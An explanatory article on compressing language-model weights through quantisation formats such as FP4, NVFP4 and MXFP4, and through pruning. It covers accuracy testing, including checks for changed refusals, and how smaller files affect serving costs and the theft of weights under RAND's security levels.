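# Model compression: its effect on serving costs and on the theft of model weights

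## Model weights and why their size matters

Model compression reduces the size of a trained AI model's weights while keeping most of what the model can do. Companies do it mainly to save money, since a smaller model needs less memory and fewer machines. Compression also makes the model easier to steal, because a smaller file takes less time to copy and the model can run on more kinds of hardware.

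Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what a model does. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. After that they normally stay fixed, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

### From weights to a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gives an average of four tokens for every three words, so a 750-word page is about 1,000 tokens.

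To continue a text, the software looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table of weights. Each list passes through a stack of layers, where the software multiplies it by large tables of weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. It uses these to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation.

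Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gives a sense of scale. The company posted the model's weights for public download in July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives 93 layers, a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and internal lists of 7,168 numbers. A square table that turns one list of that length into another would hold 7,168 × 7,168 weights, or about 51 million.

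An inference server is the machine that holds the weights and produces answers for users. It reads the weights to generate each token, so it needs them in fast memory close to the processor. When a model does not fit on one chip, the operator has to spread it over several.

Most of the largest open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which store far more weights than they use for any one token. Many of their layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion (3.7%) for each token, because it sends the token to 16 of 896 experts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models, one that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and one that uses 13 billion of its 284 billion.

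Nearly all of Kimi K3's weights are in its experts, judging by the dimensions on its model card. If each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 weights, the usual layout for this type of network, then one expert has about 33 million weights. A layer of 896 experts has 29.6 billion, and the 92 layers that use experts have 2.7 trillion in total. For any one token, 98% of the experts are idle, but the server has to keep them all ready because the next token may need different ones. The amount of arithmetic for each token therefore depends on the active parameters, while the memory required and the size of the file a thief would have to copy depend on the total.

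### Working out the size

The size of a model follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, a common format for newly trained weights, takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits per parameter it takes up 1 TB, and at 4 bits it takes up 0.5 TB.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
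|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 trillion | – | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 0.57 TB | 0.28 TB | 0.14 TB |

These figures exclude overhead. Compressed formats also store extra numbers that the software needs to decode the weights, and "bits per parameter" should be an average that includes them.

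The number of bits per parameter should also be an average over formats, because real models mix them. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering report on running the smaller DeepSeek model on older AMD chips, that model keeps its routed experts in a 4-bit format and most of its other weights in 8 bits. Weights outside the routed experts are used for almost every token, so they can hardly exceed the 13 billion active parameters. Even storing all 13 billion at 8 bits and the other 271 billion at 4 would take 13 GB plus 135.5 GB, or about 149 GB. That averages 4.2 bits per parameter and is only 5% more than the table's figure for 4 bits throughout.

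The companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders have to guess how large the models are. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, assume about 1 TB for a frontier model. A reader who replied to their post suggested 1 to 10 TB, partly because Elon Musk has said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 each have 3 trillion parameters, or 1.5 TB at 4 bits per parameter and 3 TB at 8. The higher range looks more plausible, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" and Kimi K3 already exceeds 1 TB at 4 bits.

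### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Pruning removes individual weights or whole parts of the network. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

The usual measure of compression is the compression ratio, the original size divided by the compressed size. The ratio means little unless the original format is given, because a 4-bit file is 4× smaller than a 16-bit original but only 2× smaller than an 8-bit one.

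Lossless compression restores every bit of the original, as a zip file does, while lossy compression restores an approximation, as a JPEG does. Quantisation and pruning are normally lossy, and they work because a model can tolerate small errors in its weights, though people have to test to find out how much error. Distillation goes further, since the student is a different network and nobody can recover the teacher's weights from it. Lossless methods shrink weights less than they shrink many other kinds of data. Rinberg and colleagues point out, for example, that text is inherently more compressible than weights.

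### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of their owner's systems. Weights are attractive to thieves because they contain the result of nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. The owner also loses control over how a stolen copy is used, because it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts only on its own servers.

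The owner of a model cannot take back a leaked copy of its weights. RAND knows of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights leaked permanently. It cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

By RAND's account a thief with the weights needs only two more things. One is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under $0.005 per thousand tokens in 2024. (RAND converts this to about $0.0065 per word, which must be a slip for per thousand words.)

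That price assumes that somebody already has the machines and runs them efficiently, a demanding assumption for the largest models. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for efficient service. The model's 1.4 TB of weights would fit on far fewer, but a thief who wanted to serve many users would need roughly that many.

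A thief would also need code and staff to run the model. Kimi K3's attention mechanism does not suit the standard way of caching repeated prompts, so Moonshot wrote new code for it and contributed that to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. A thief who stole a secret model with an unusual design would have to write such code without help. Unfamiliar hardware adds to the work. The AMD chips in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* have no native 4-bit arithmetic, so the engineers had to unpack the weights during use, handle their scaling factors and sort tokens by expert, even though the model's design is public.

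None of this would stop a government or a rival AI company. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". That seems right for a thief who already runs large models, but much too strong for a small criminal group. They add that know-how is in some ways more valuable because it also helps to build the next model, though only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

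Their comparison also points to what they call a "size defense", which protects weights but not research ideas, since a valuable idea can leak in an overheard phone call. RAND made the same point about size in 2024, when it listed among its working assumptions that terabytes of data are easier to watch, and harder to copy unnoticed, than a short document.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a model's size protects its weights from theft depends on who is attacking. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 attack methods and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes a system that can probably stop a certain class of attacker.

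| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
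| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The requirements rise steeply with each level. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL4 also adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are kept, and SL5 keeps them on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks, and in 2024 it thought that nobody could yet build one. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that uses existing technology to protect weights while a model is running. The design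 requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Commercial practice is well below that. In February 2026 Anthropic said the protections for its most capable models were aimed at most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. SL3 covers such insiders, so these protections fall somewhat short of it.

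The large size of model weights protects them most against an attacker who has broken in over the network and has to send the data out the same way. It protects them much less against someone with physical access, because a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes.

### A cost and an obstacle

Compressing a model's weights makes the model cheaper to serve and the weights easier to steal over a network. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight cuts the trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to 0.5 TB, so the operator needs a quarter of the memory to hold it. Now suppose an attacker controls the server, but an egress limit caps the data leaving it at 1 TB a day, roughly the amount of text that Rinberg and colleagues think OpenAI sends its users daily. The attacker would need two days to extract the 16-bit weights but only twelve hours to extract the 4-bit weights, which leaves the security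 team a quarter of the time to notice and respond. The attacker would also need fewer chips to run the compressed model.

An operator compresses a model's weights only as far as the model still answers well and quickly. A thief can compress them again before sending them and take as long as necessary to unpack them afterwards, so the size of the file on the server is only an upper limit on how much data the thief has to send.

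## Quantisation: storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list, so the file only has to store that value's position on the list. Four bits per weight allow a list of 16 values. The model keeps its architecture and parameter count, and an engineer can quantise it without the original training data, which makes quantisation the easiest of the three compression methods to try first.

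Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model. Quantisation-aware training continues training the model with the rounding applied, so that the weights can adapt to it. Both methods round the weights in the same way.

### Rounding a block by hand

Engineers call the list of allowed values a grid. The grid is fixed, but the weights in one layer may be many times larger than those in another, so the software first divides them by a scale. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, set out the calculation like this:

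stored value = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest value on the grid

restored weight = stored value × scale

The scale usually maps the largest weight to the largest grid value. A single scale would fit a whole table of weights poorly, so current formats divide the table into short blocks and store a scale for each block.

The 4-bit floating-point grid, FP4, uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. It contains 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Suppose a block holds the eight weights in the first column below. The largest is 0.60, so the scale is 0.60 ÷ 6 = 0.10.

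| Weight | Divided by 0.10 | Nearest FP4 value | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| −0.22 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.29 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0095. About 85% of that comes from a single weight, 0.49, which fell into the wide gap between 4 and 6.

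The eight weights took up 128 bits at 16 bits each. They now take up 32 bits, plus 8 for the scale, or 5 bits per weight. A longer block would spread the scale's 8 bits over more weights, but the same scale would then have to suit more weights.

### Four number formats

Eight-bit floating point (FP8) is the cautious choice. Most developers store weights in the version with four exponent bits, three fraction bits and a maximum value of 448. Its rounding error is at most about 6% of a weight, except very close to zero. In FP4, the error can reach 20% even for scaled values of 1 or more.

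Four-bit integer (INT4) values are evenly spaced, normally from −7 to 7. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the largest INT4 value is only 7 times the smallest positive value, compared with 12 times for FP4. FP4 therefore better represents blocks that mix large and small weights.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use the FP4 grid but differ in their scales. MXFP4, an open industry standard, has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, and the scale must be a power of two. NVFP4, which NVIDIA designed for its Blackwell chips, has one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights. That scale is an FP8 number, so it can take values between the powers of two. NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale for the whole table of weights.

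| Format | Weights per scale | Bits per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | Varies, often thousands | 8.0 | 1.00 TB |
| INT4 | Varies, often 128 with a 16-bit scale | 4.125 | 0.52 TB |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 0.53 TB |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 0.56 TB |

Quantised files are somewhat larger in practice than their format implies. In theory, NVFP4 makes a model 3.6× smaller than its 16-bit original, but Red Hat (2026) measured about 3.3× for Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That is about 4.8 bits per parameter, presumably because some layers stayed at higher precision.

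MXFP4's coarse scale would increase the error for the eight weights above. Their ideal scale was 0.10, and the nearest powers of two are 0.0625 and 0.125. The largest weight would be out of range at 0.0625, so MXFP4 would use 0.125. That weight would then come back as 0.50 instead of 0.60, and the total squared error would rise from 0.0095 to 0.0167.

Whole models show the same effect. Cook and colleagues quantised the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and measured its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point in a text. It was 9.34 at 16 bits, 9.85 in NVFP4 and 11.92 in MXFP4.

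### Why outliers do the damage

An outlier is a value far larger than its neighbours. The table gives the total squared error before and after the 0.60 in the example is changed to an outlier of 3.00, with the other seven weights unchanged.

| Format | Largest weight 0.60 | Largest weight 3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, no scale | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| INT4 | 0.0066 | 0.1038 |
| FP4 with a power-of-two scale, as in MXFP4 | 0.0167 | 0.0295 |
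| FP4 with a finer scale, as in NVFP4 | 0.0095 | 0.0295 |

The outlier is stored exactly, but it makes the scale so large that 0.12, 0.05 and −0.08 all round to zero in every 4-bit format. The error in INT4 grows sixteenfold. Without the outlier, INT4 was the best of the 4-bit formats, and Cook and colleagues also think it may suit models with very few outliers. FP8 is barely affected by the outlier, because its steps are smaller for smaller weights.

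Small blocks limit the harm because an outlier can only affect the block it is in. They work well enough in NVFP4 that most of the remaining error has another source. Cook and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with exact scales and rounded values, then with rounded scales and exact values. Exact scales made little difference, while exact values restored the model's performance completely. They then rounded only the values above a certain size and found that most of the harm came from scaled values near 5, where FP4 has no grid point. The 0.49 in the worked example is one of these.

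Activations, the numbers a model computes from its input as it runs, also contain outliers. An operator can leave them at 16 bits and store only the weights in 4, which saves memory. For the chip to multiply in 4 bits, the software must also round the activations, in real time and for inputs nobody has seen. Many papers write this as W4A4, for 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations.

### Correcting the error

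Cook and colleagues deal with the gap near 5 by scaling each block twice, once so that its largest weight becomes 6 and once so that it becomes 4, and keeping the version with the smaller squared error. In the worked example, the second version has a scale of 0.15. The weight of 0.49 becomes 3.27, rounds to 3 and comes back as 0.45, and the total error falls from 0.0095 to 0.0034. With the outlier of 3.00 in the block, scaling to 6 gives the smaller error, so the software keeps that version. Trying both adds less than 15% to quantisation time. The method needs NVFP4's finer scales, because MXFP4 cannot store a scale that is 50% larger.

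GPTQ, an older method, allows rounding errors but makes them cancel out. It rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, using sample text to measure which inputs tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the weights 0.49 and −0.08 always receive the same input, so that only their sum, 0.41, matters. Rounding them separately gives 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. GPTQ would round the first to 0.40, add the missing 0.09 to the second to make 0.01, and round that to zero, giving a sum of 0.40.

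AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most, which are those multiplied by large activations. It might double such a weight before rounding and halve the matching activation, so that their product stays the same. On an evenly spaced grid, this halves the typical rounding error, as long as the block's largest weight does not change. The gain is smaller on the FP4 grid because the steps widen as the values grow.

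Rotation spreads an outlier over its neighbours. It usually uses the Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the values in a block in a fixed pattern. The transform turns the four numbers 3, 0, 0, 0 into 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, which fit a grid much better. The software rotates the activations to match, so without rounding the layer's output would be unchanged.

Engineers developed these three methods mainly for integer formats, and they help much less in NVFP4. *ARCQuant* (2026) reports average accuracy on five tasks of 70.45% for plain rounding, 70.40% for activation scaling (a relative of AWQ) and 70.18% for rotation. NVFP4's small blocks already confine the outliers, so rotation has little left to correct, and it can spread a large value to weights that were previously unaffected.

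For Llama-3.1-8B, Cook and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.54 at 16 bits and 8.43 after plain rounding to NVFP4. GPTQ and AWQ each lowered it to 8.33, the choice of scale (4 or 6) lowered it to 8.30, and AWQ combined with that choice lowered it to 8.24. The best combination therefore recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Combining corrections does not always help. Across their models, the gap to 16 bits was about a third wider with GPTQ and the choice of scale together than with GPTQ alone.

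Recovering more of the loss usually takes further training. Rounding complicates this because a tiny change to a weight normally leaves its rounded value the same, which gives the training program no indication of which way to move the weight. Quantisation-aware training therefore keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. The program computes the model's output with the rounded weights, calculates a correction as if they had not been rounded, and applies it to the copy. Small corrections add up in the copy until the weight rounds to a different grid value. In a variant called quantisation-aware distillation, the program trains the rounded model to match the original's output probabilities.

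### Training in 4 bits from the start

NVIDIA has gone further and run most of a model's original training in 4 bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two versions of a 12-billion-parameter model, each trained on 10 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and the other in FP8. The 4-bit version's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit version's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher.

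| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 81.87 | 85.53 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

NVIDIA suspects that the lower code scores are noise. That is plausible, since two of the maths scores rose by just as much. But the scores fell on both code tests, and there was only one run of each kind.

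NVIDIA ran all the tests at 16 bits, so these scores show that 4-bit training produced a good model, but not how well that model would do if it were rounded to 4 bits for serving. The training wasn't entirely in 4 bits either, since the engineers kept 16% of the model's main layers at 16 bits. In their experiments, training broke down when all of those layers were in FP4. They also rotated some of the values and rounded the training corrections up or down at random, with odds that make the errors average out. Leaving out either measure made the loss worse.

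The same paper compares the two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model. The final loss was about 2.5% higher than the 16-bit version's with MXFP4, and 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

Castro and colleagues trained models with every large multiplication in MXFP4. They describe a low-precision model as performing like a higher-precision one with fewer parameters and less training text. For their method, Quartet, the factors were 0.64 for parameters and 0.94 for data, relative to 8-bit training. MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per weight, so the same memory holds 8 ÷ 4.25 = 1.88 times as many weights as in FP8. Multiplying by 0.64 gives 1.2, so a developer with a fixed amount of memory would still gain about 20% in effective parameters. However, the factors come from models with only 30 million parameters. At 7 billion, Castro and colleagues checked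 that training stayed stable, which is a weaker test.

Cook and colleagues added their choice of scales to NVIDIA's recipe and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The change closed 22% of the gap in training loss between NVFP4 and 16-bit training.

### Models released in 4 bits

Several developers now publish mixture-of-experts models in 4 bits, and in most cases only the experts are in that format.

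| Model | Release | 4-bit format | How the developer got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | August 2025 | MXFP4 | Quantisation-aware training of the experts |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | November 2025 | INT4 | Quantisation-aware training of the experts |
| DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek | 2026 | FP4 | Quantisation-aware training of the experts |
| Kimi K3, NVIDIA's version | August 2026 | NVFP4 | Conversion with NVIDIA's own software |
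| Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA | October 2026 | NVFP4 | Quantisation-aware distillation |

*Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts in gpt-oss hold more than 90% of its parameters. At 4.25 bits each, 120 billion parameters take up about 64 GB, compared with 240 GB at 16 bits, so the model fits on a single 80 GB chip.

Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that the company did not simply round the finished model because reasoning models write very long answers, and quantisation often makes such models substantially worse. All of the company's published scores for the model are for the INT4 version, so they describe the version people download but do not show how much the rounding lowered performance. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, calls the savings "lossless". Quantisation itself is lossy, so this can only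 mean that scores did not fall.

NVIDIA (2026) offers a converted version of Kimi K3 for developers who want to run it on NVIDIA chips. Anyone who fine-tunes a 4-bit model also has to convert the weights. In its guide to gpt-oss, NVIDIA converts them back to 16-bit numbers, fine-tunes them, and then uses quantisation-aware training to return them to 4 bits.

### How much accuracy 4 bits costs

Developers who test their own models usually find an average loss of about 1%. Huang and colleagues cite NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in which rounding from FP8 to NVFP4 lowered the score from 85 to 84 on MMLU-Pro and from 81 to 80 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 89 to 91, but the contest has only 30 problems, so a two-point gain is less than one problem and too small to be meaningful.

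*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the most useful comparison of 8 and 4 bits, because it covers a family of models ranging from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The 8-bit format, FP8, barely lowered scores. The 4-bit format, NVFP4, lowered them by between 0.6 and 1.1 points, with the largest drops in the smallest models, and the developers traced the loss to the 4-bit activations. The comparison doesn't cover long documents.

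*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 4-bit release keeps a median of 99.5% of the original's accuracy across 35 benchmarks. Because this is a median, accuracy could have fallen much further on up to 17 of the benchmarks without changing the figure.

Some tasks lose more accuracy than average. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits and in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, using the same prompts and five repeat runs. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 3.8 points, from 85.8% to 82.0%, on GSM8K, a maths test. The first drop is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and the second is about twice the uncertainty in either score. Each test had only 200 questions, so this is modest evidence about one model, but it supports the paper's rule that a good result on a knowledge test is not enough to approve a 4-bit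 model for maths or code.

Quantisation may also harm instruction-following more than most other abilities. In *QUASAR* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 1.5 points on average over nine tests after standard quantisation-aware training in NVFP4, but 4.2 points on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions about length and format. The paper's improved training method reduced these losses to 1.0 and 3.6 points.

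The same paper tested a 9-billion-parameter model on long conversations and on answers of up to 32,000 tokens. Some long answers from the quantised models did not finish within that limit, a problem that multiple-choice tests cannot reveal. The improved method did better than the standard one on both tasks, so how a developer recovers accuracy affects long tasks as well as short ones.

Long answers are vulnerable because each token depends on those before it, and *ReSET* (2026) notes that quantisation errors can accumulate. Suppose rounding causes one serious mistake in every 100,000 tokens and the model never catches its mistakes. A 500-token answer would go wrong 0.5% of the time, and a 30,000-token chain of reasoning 26% of the time. Real models catch some mistakes, so these figures overstate the effect, but they show how a model can pass every short test and still fail long ones.

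### Testing a compressed model

The most sensitive test compares probabilities directly. The engineer runs the original and the compressed model over the same text and records the probability that each gives to every possible next token. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose that, for a borderline request, the original gives 60% to a token that begins a refusal and 40% to one that begins an answer, and compression changes these to 45% and 55%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.55), or about 0.045. Even with a divergence this small, a server that always picks the most likely token would now comply where it used to refuse.

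An average over millions of tokens can hide places where the quantised model differs from the original, because most tokens are easy to predict. It helps to check the worst 1% of positions too, and how often the two models rank the same token first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, evaluates the model's NVFP4 release using both KL divergence and agreement on the first choice, over sequences of 32,768 tokens. Long sequences matter because a model can match the original on the first page of a document and diverge from it later.

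These measures can also reveal outright failures. A model stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, and operators often quantise this cache as well. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) tested the default NVFP4 setting for the cache in vLLM, the serving program, on one of Alibaba's smaller models. Perplexity rose from 6.27 to 1,542, meaning the model was producing nonsense. The default 8-bit setting also failed on this model, with a perplexity of 231, but it raised perplexity by less than 1% on Llama-3.1-8B. The same setting can therefore work on one model and fail on another, even at 8 bits.

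The next test is to count changed answers. Suppose the original model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the compressed model gets 50 of those wrong but 45 others newly right. Accuracy has fallen by only half a point, but 95 answers have switched between right and wrong, and customers who relied on the 50 will notice. The engineer can check whether chance could explain the drop in accuracy by squaring the difference between the two counts and dividing by their sum. A result above about 3.8 would happen by chance less than one time in twenty. Here the result is 25 ÷ 95, or 0.26, which is consistent with chance. If the model had lost 60 answers and gained 20, the result would be 1,600 ÷ 80, or 20, which is clear evidence of harm. Models that choose tokens at random also change their answers from one run to the next, so the engineer should run the original twice to see how many answers change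 without compression.

The test questions should be hard and resemble the work the model will do. They should include long reasoning problems, code that the tester can run, and documents as long as those users will send. The tester should also record how many answers never finish. When a model can decline to answer, counting right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" separately is useful, as Reflection does for Beam, because a compressed model that guesses more often can keep its accuracy while giving many more wrong answers.

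Refusals need a separate test that includes both harmful requests the original model refuses and harmless ones that sound alarming. Ordinary benchmarks contain few of either. Recovery training may not protect refusals, because a typical training mixture contains little data on them. In the demonstrations Reflection used for the model that taught Beam its conversational behaviour, safety examples made up only 0.18% of the tokens. A short recovery run on a similar mixture would include very few safety examples.

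### When to go back to 8 bits

Different failures call for different repairs, and most do not require the whole model to go back to 8 bits.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense from the first sentence | A wrong or missing scale, or a software fault | Correct the settings, since 8 bits may fail too |
| Good answers to short prompts, bad ones about long documents | The quantised cache | Return the cache to 8 or 16 bits |
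| Long answers that repeat themselves or never end | Small errors that build up | 8-bit activations, then quantisation-aware training |
| Steady knowledge scores but worse maths or code | Rounding in a few sensitive layers | Keep those layers at 8 or 16 bits |
| More or fewer refusals | Small shifts in probability at the start of an answer | Recovery training that includes refusals |

Raising the activations to 8 bits is a sensible early step because it leaves the weights, and therefore the file size, unchanged. *K2-Horizon* suggests that this would remove most of the loss. The drawback is slower arithmetic on chips that can multiply in 4 bits.

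If these repairs fail, the engineer should move the whole model to FP8. FP8 is also the better starting point when the model is small, when its answers run to tens of thousands of tokens, or when nobody has time to test it properly. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1 TB in FP8 instead of 0.56 TB. Testers should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable on each task, because the savings make it tempting to excuse a bad result afterwards.

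Models released only in 4 bits, such as gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, are an exception. Storing their weights in 8 bits would nearly double the file size without improving accuracy, because the weights would keep the same rounded values.

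## Pruning: removing weights

Unlike quantisation, pruning deletes some of the weights and leaves the rest at their original precision. How much this saves depends on the pattern of the resulting zeros, because a chip saves time only on zeros it can skip.

### Scattered weights, two in four, or whole parts

Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that matter least to zero. It does less harm than other kinds of pruning that remove the same number of weights, but it leaves the zeros scattered through the weight matrices. The file then has to record the positions of the remaining weights, and chips designed to multiply dense matrices gain little speed.

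Two-in-four (2:4) pruning removes two of every four consecutive weights by setting them to zero. *SpenseGPT* (2026) lists NVIDIA, AMD and Meta chips that can skip these zeros, which makes multiplication up to twice as fast. The full gain appears only when the chip processes many tokens at once. With few tokens, the pruned multiplication was sometimes slower than the ordinary one.

Structured pruning removes whole layers, whole experts, or channels, which are single rows or columns of the weight tables. This leaves an ordinary, smaller model that needs no record of the remaining weights' positions and no special chip. But structured pruning also removes useful weights along with useless ones, so developers usually retrain the model afterwards.

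### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the fact that a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large input. Suppose a group of four weights has to lose two:

| Weight | Typical size of its input | Magnitude | Magnitude × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| −0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
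| 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weights 0.12 and 0.05. Wanda, the method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), measures the inputs on sample text and ranks the weights by the last column. It therefore removes −0.31 and 0.05. If the inputs vary independently, the squared error in the output is 1.45 with magnitude pruning and 0.11 with Wanda.

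*SparseGPT* (2023) estimates how much deleting a weight would change the output if the remaining weights were adjusted to compensate. Suppose the weights −0.31 and 0.49 always receive the same input. Deleting −0.31 and changing 0.49 to 0.18 leaves the output exactly as it was. GPTQ applies the same idea to rounding. SparseGPT removed at least half the weights of two models with about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours, without retraining and with little loss in performance on the tests of the time.

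Both methods are now mainly baselines and starting points. They work much less well with the stricter two-in-four pattern and on reasoning tests. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B to that pattern without retraining and served it in FP8. Perplexity rose from 6.36 to 17.82, and accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, fell from 55% to 3%. Later work has therefore either trained the model after pruning or removed whole parts of it instead.

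### Why the savings do not multiply

Two-in-four pruning deletes half the weights but shrinks the file by less than half, because the file also needs a 2-bit index for each kept weight to record which of the four positions it came from. Four 16-bit weights take up 64 bits. After pruning, two weights and two indices take up 32 + 4 = 36 bits, or 56% of the original. Four 4-bit weights take up 16 bits, and pruning leaves 8 + 4 = 12 bits, or 75%. The indices take up a larger share of the file when the weights have fewer bits, because each index stays at 2 bits.

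The table adds the errors that Qin calculated for random numbers drawn from a bell curve, each compared with the error of an unpruned format of about the same size. The figures for bits per weight do not include scales.

| Precision of kept weights | Bits per weight after pruning | Share of unpruned size | Error | Unpruned alternative | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 9 | 56% | 36.4% | 8-bit integers | 0.6% |
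| 8 bits | 5 | 63% | 36.4% | 5-bit integers | 5.5% |
| 4 bits | 3 | 75% | 37.3% | 3-bit integers | 27.4% |

Reducing a trillion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 4 and deleting half the weights shrinks the file from 2 TB to 0.375 TB, a ratio of 5.3×. Multiplying the 4× reduction from using fewer bits by 2× for the deleted weights would incorrectly give 0.25 TB.

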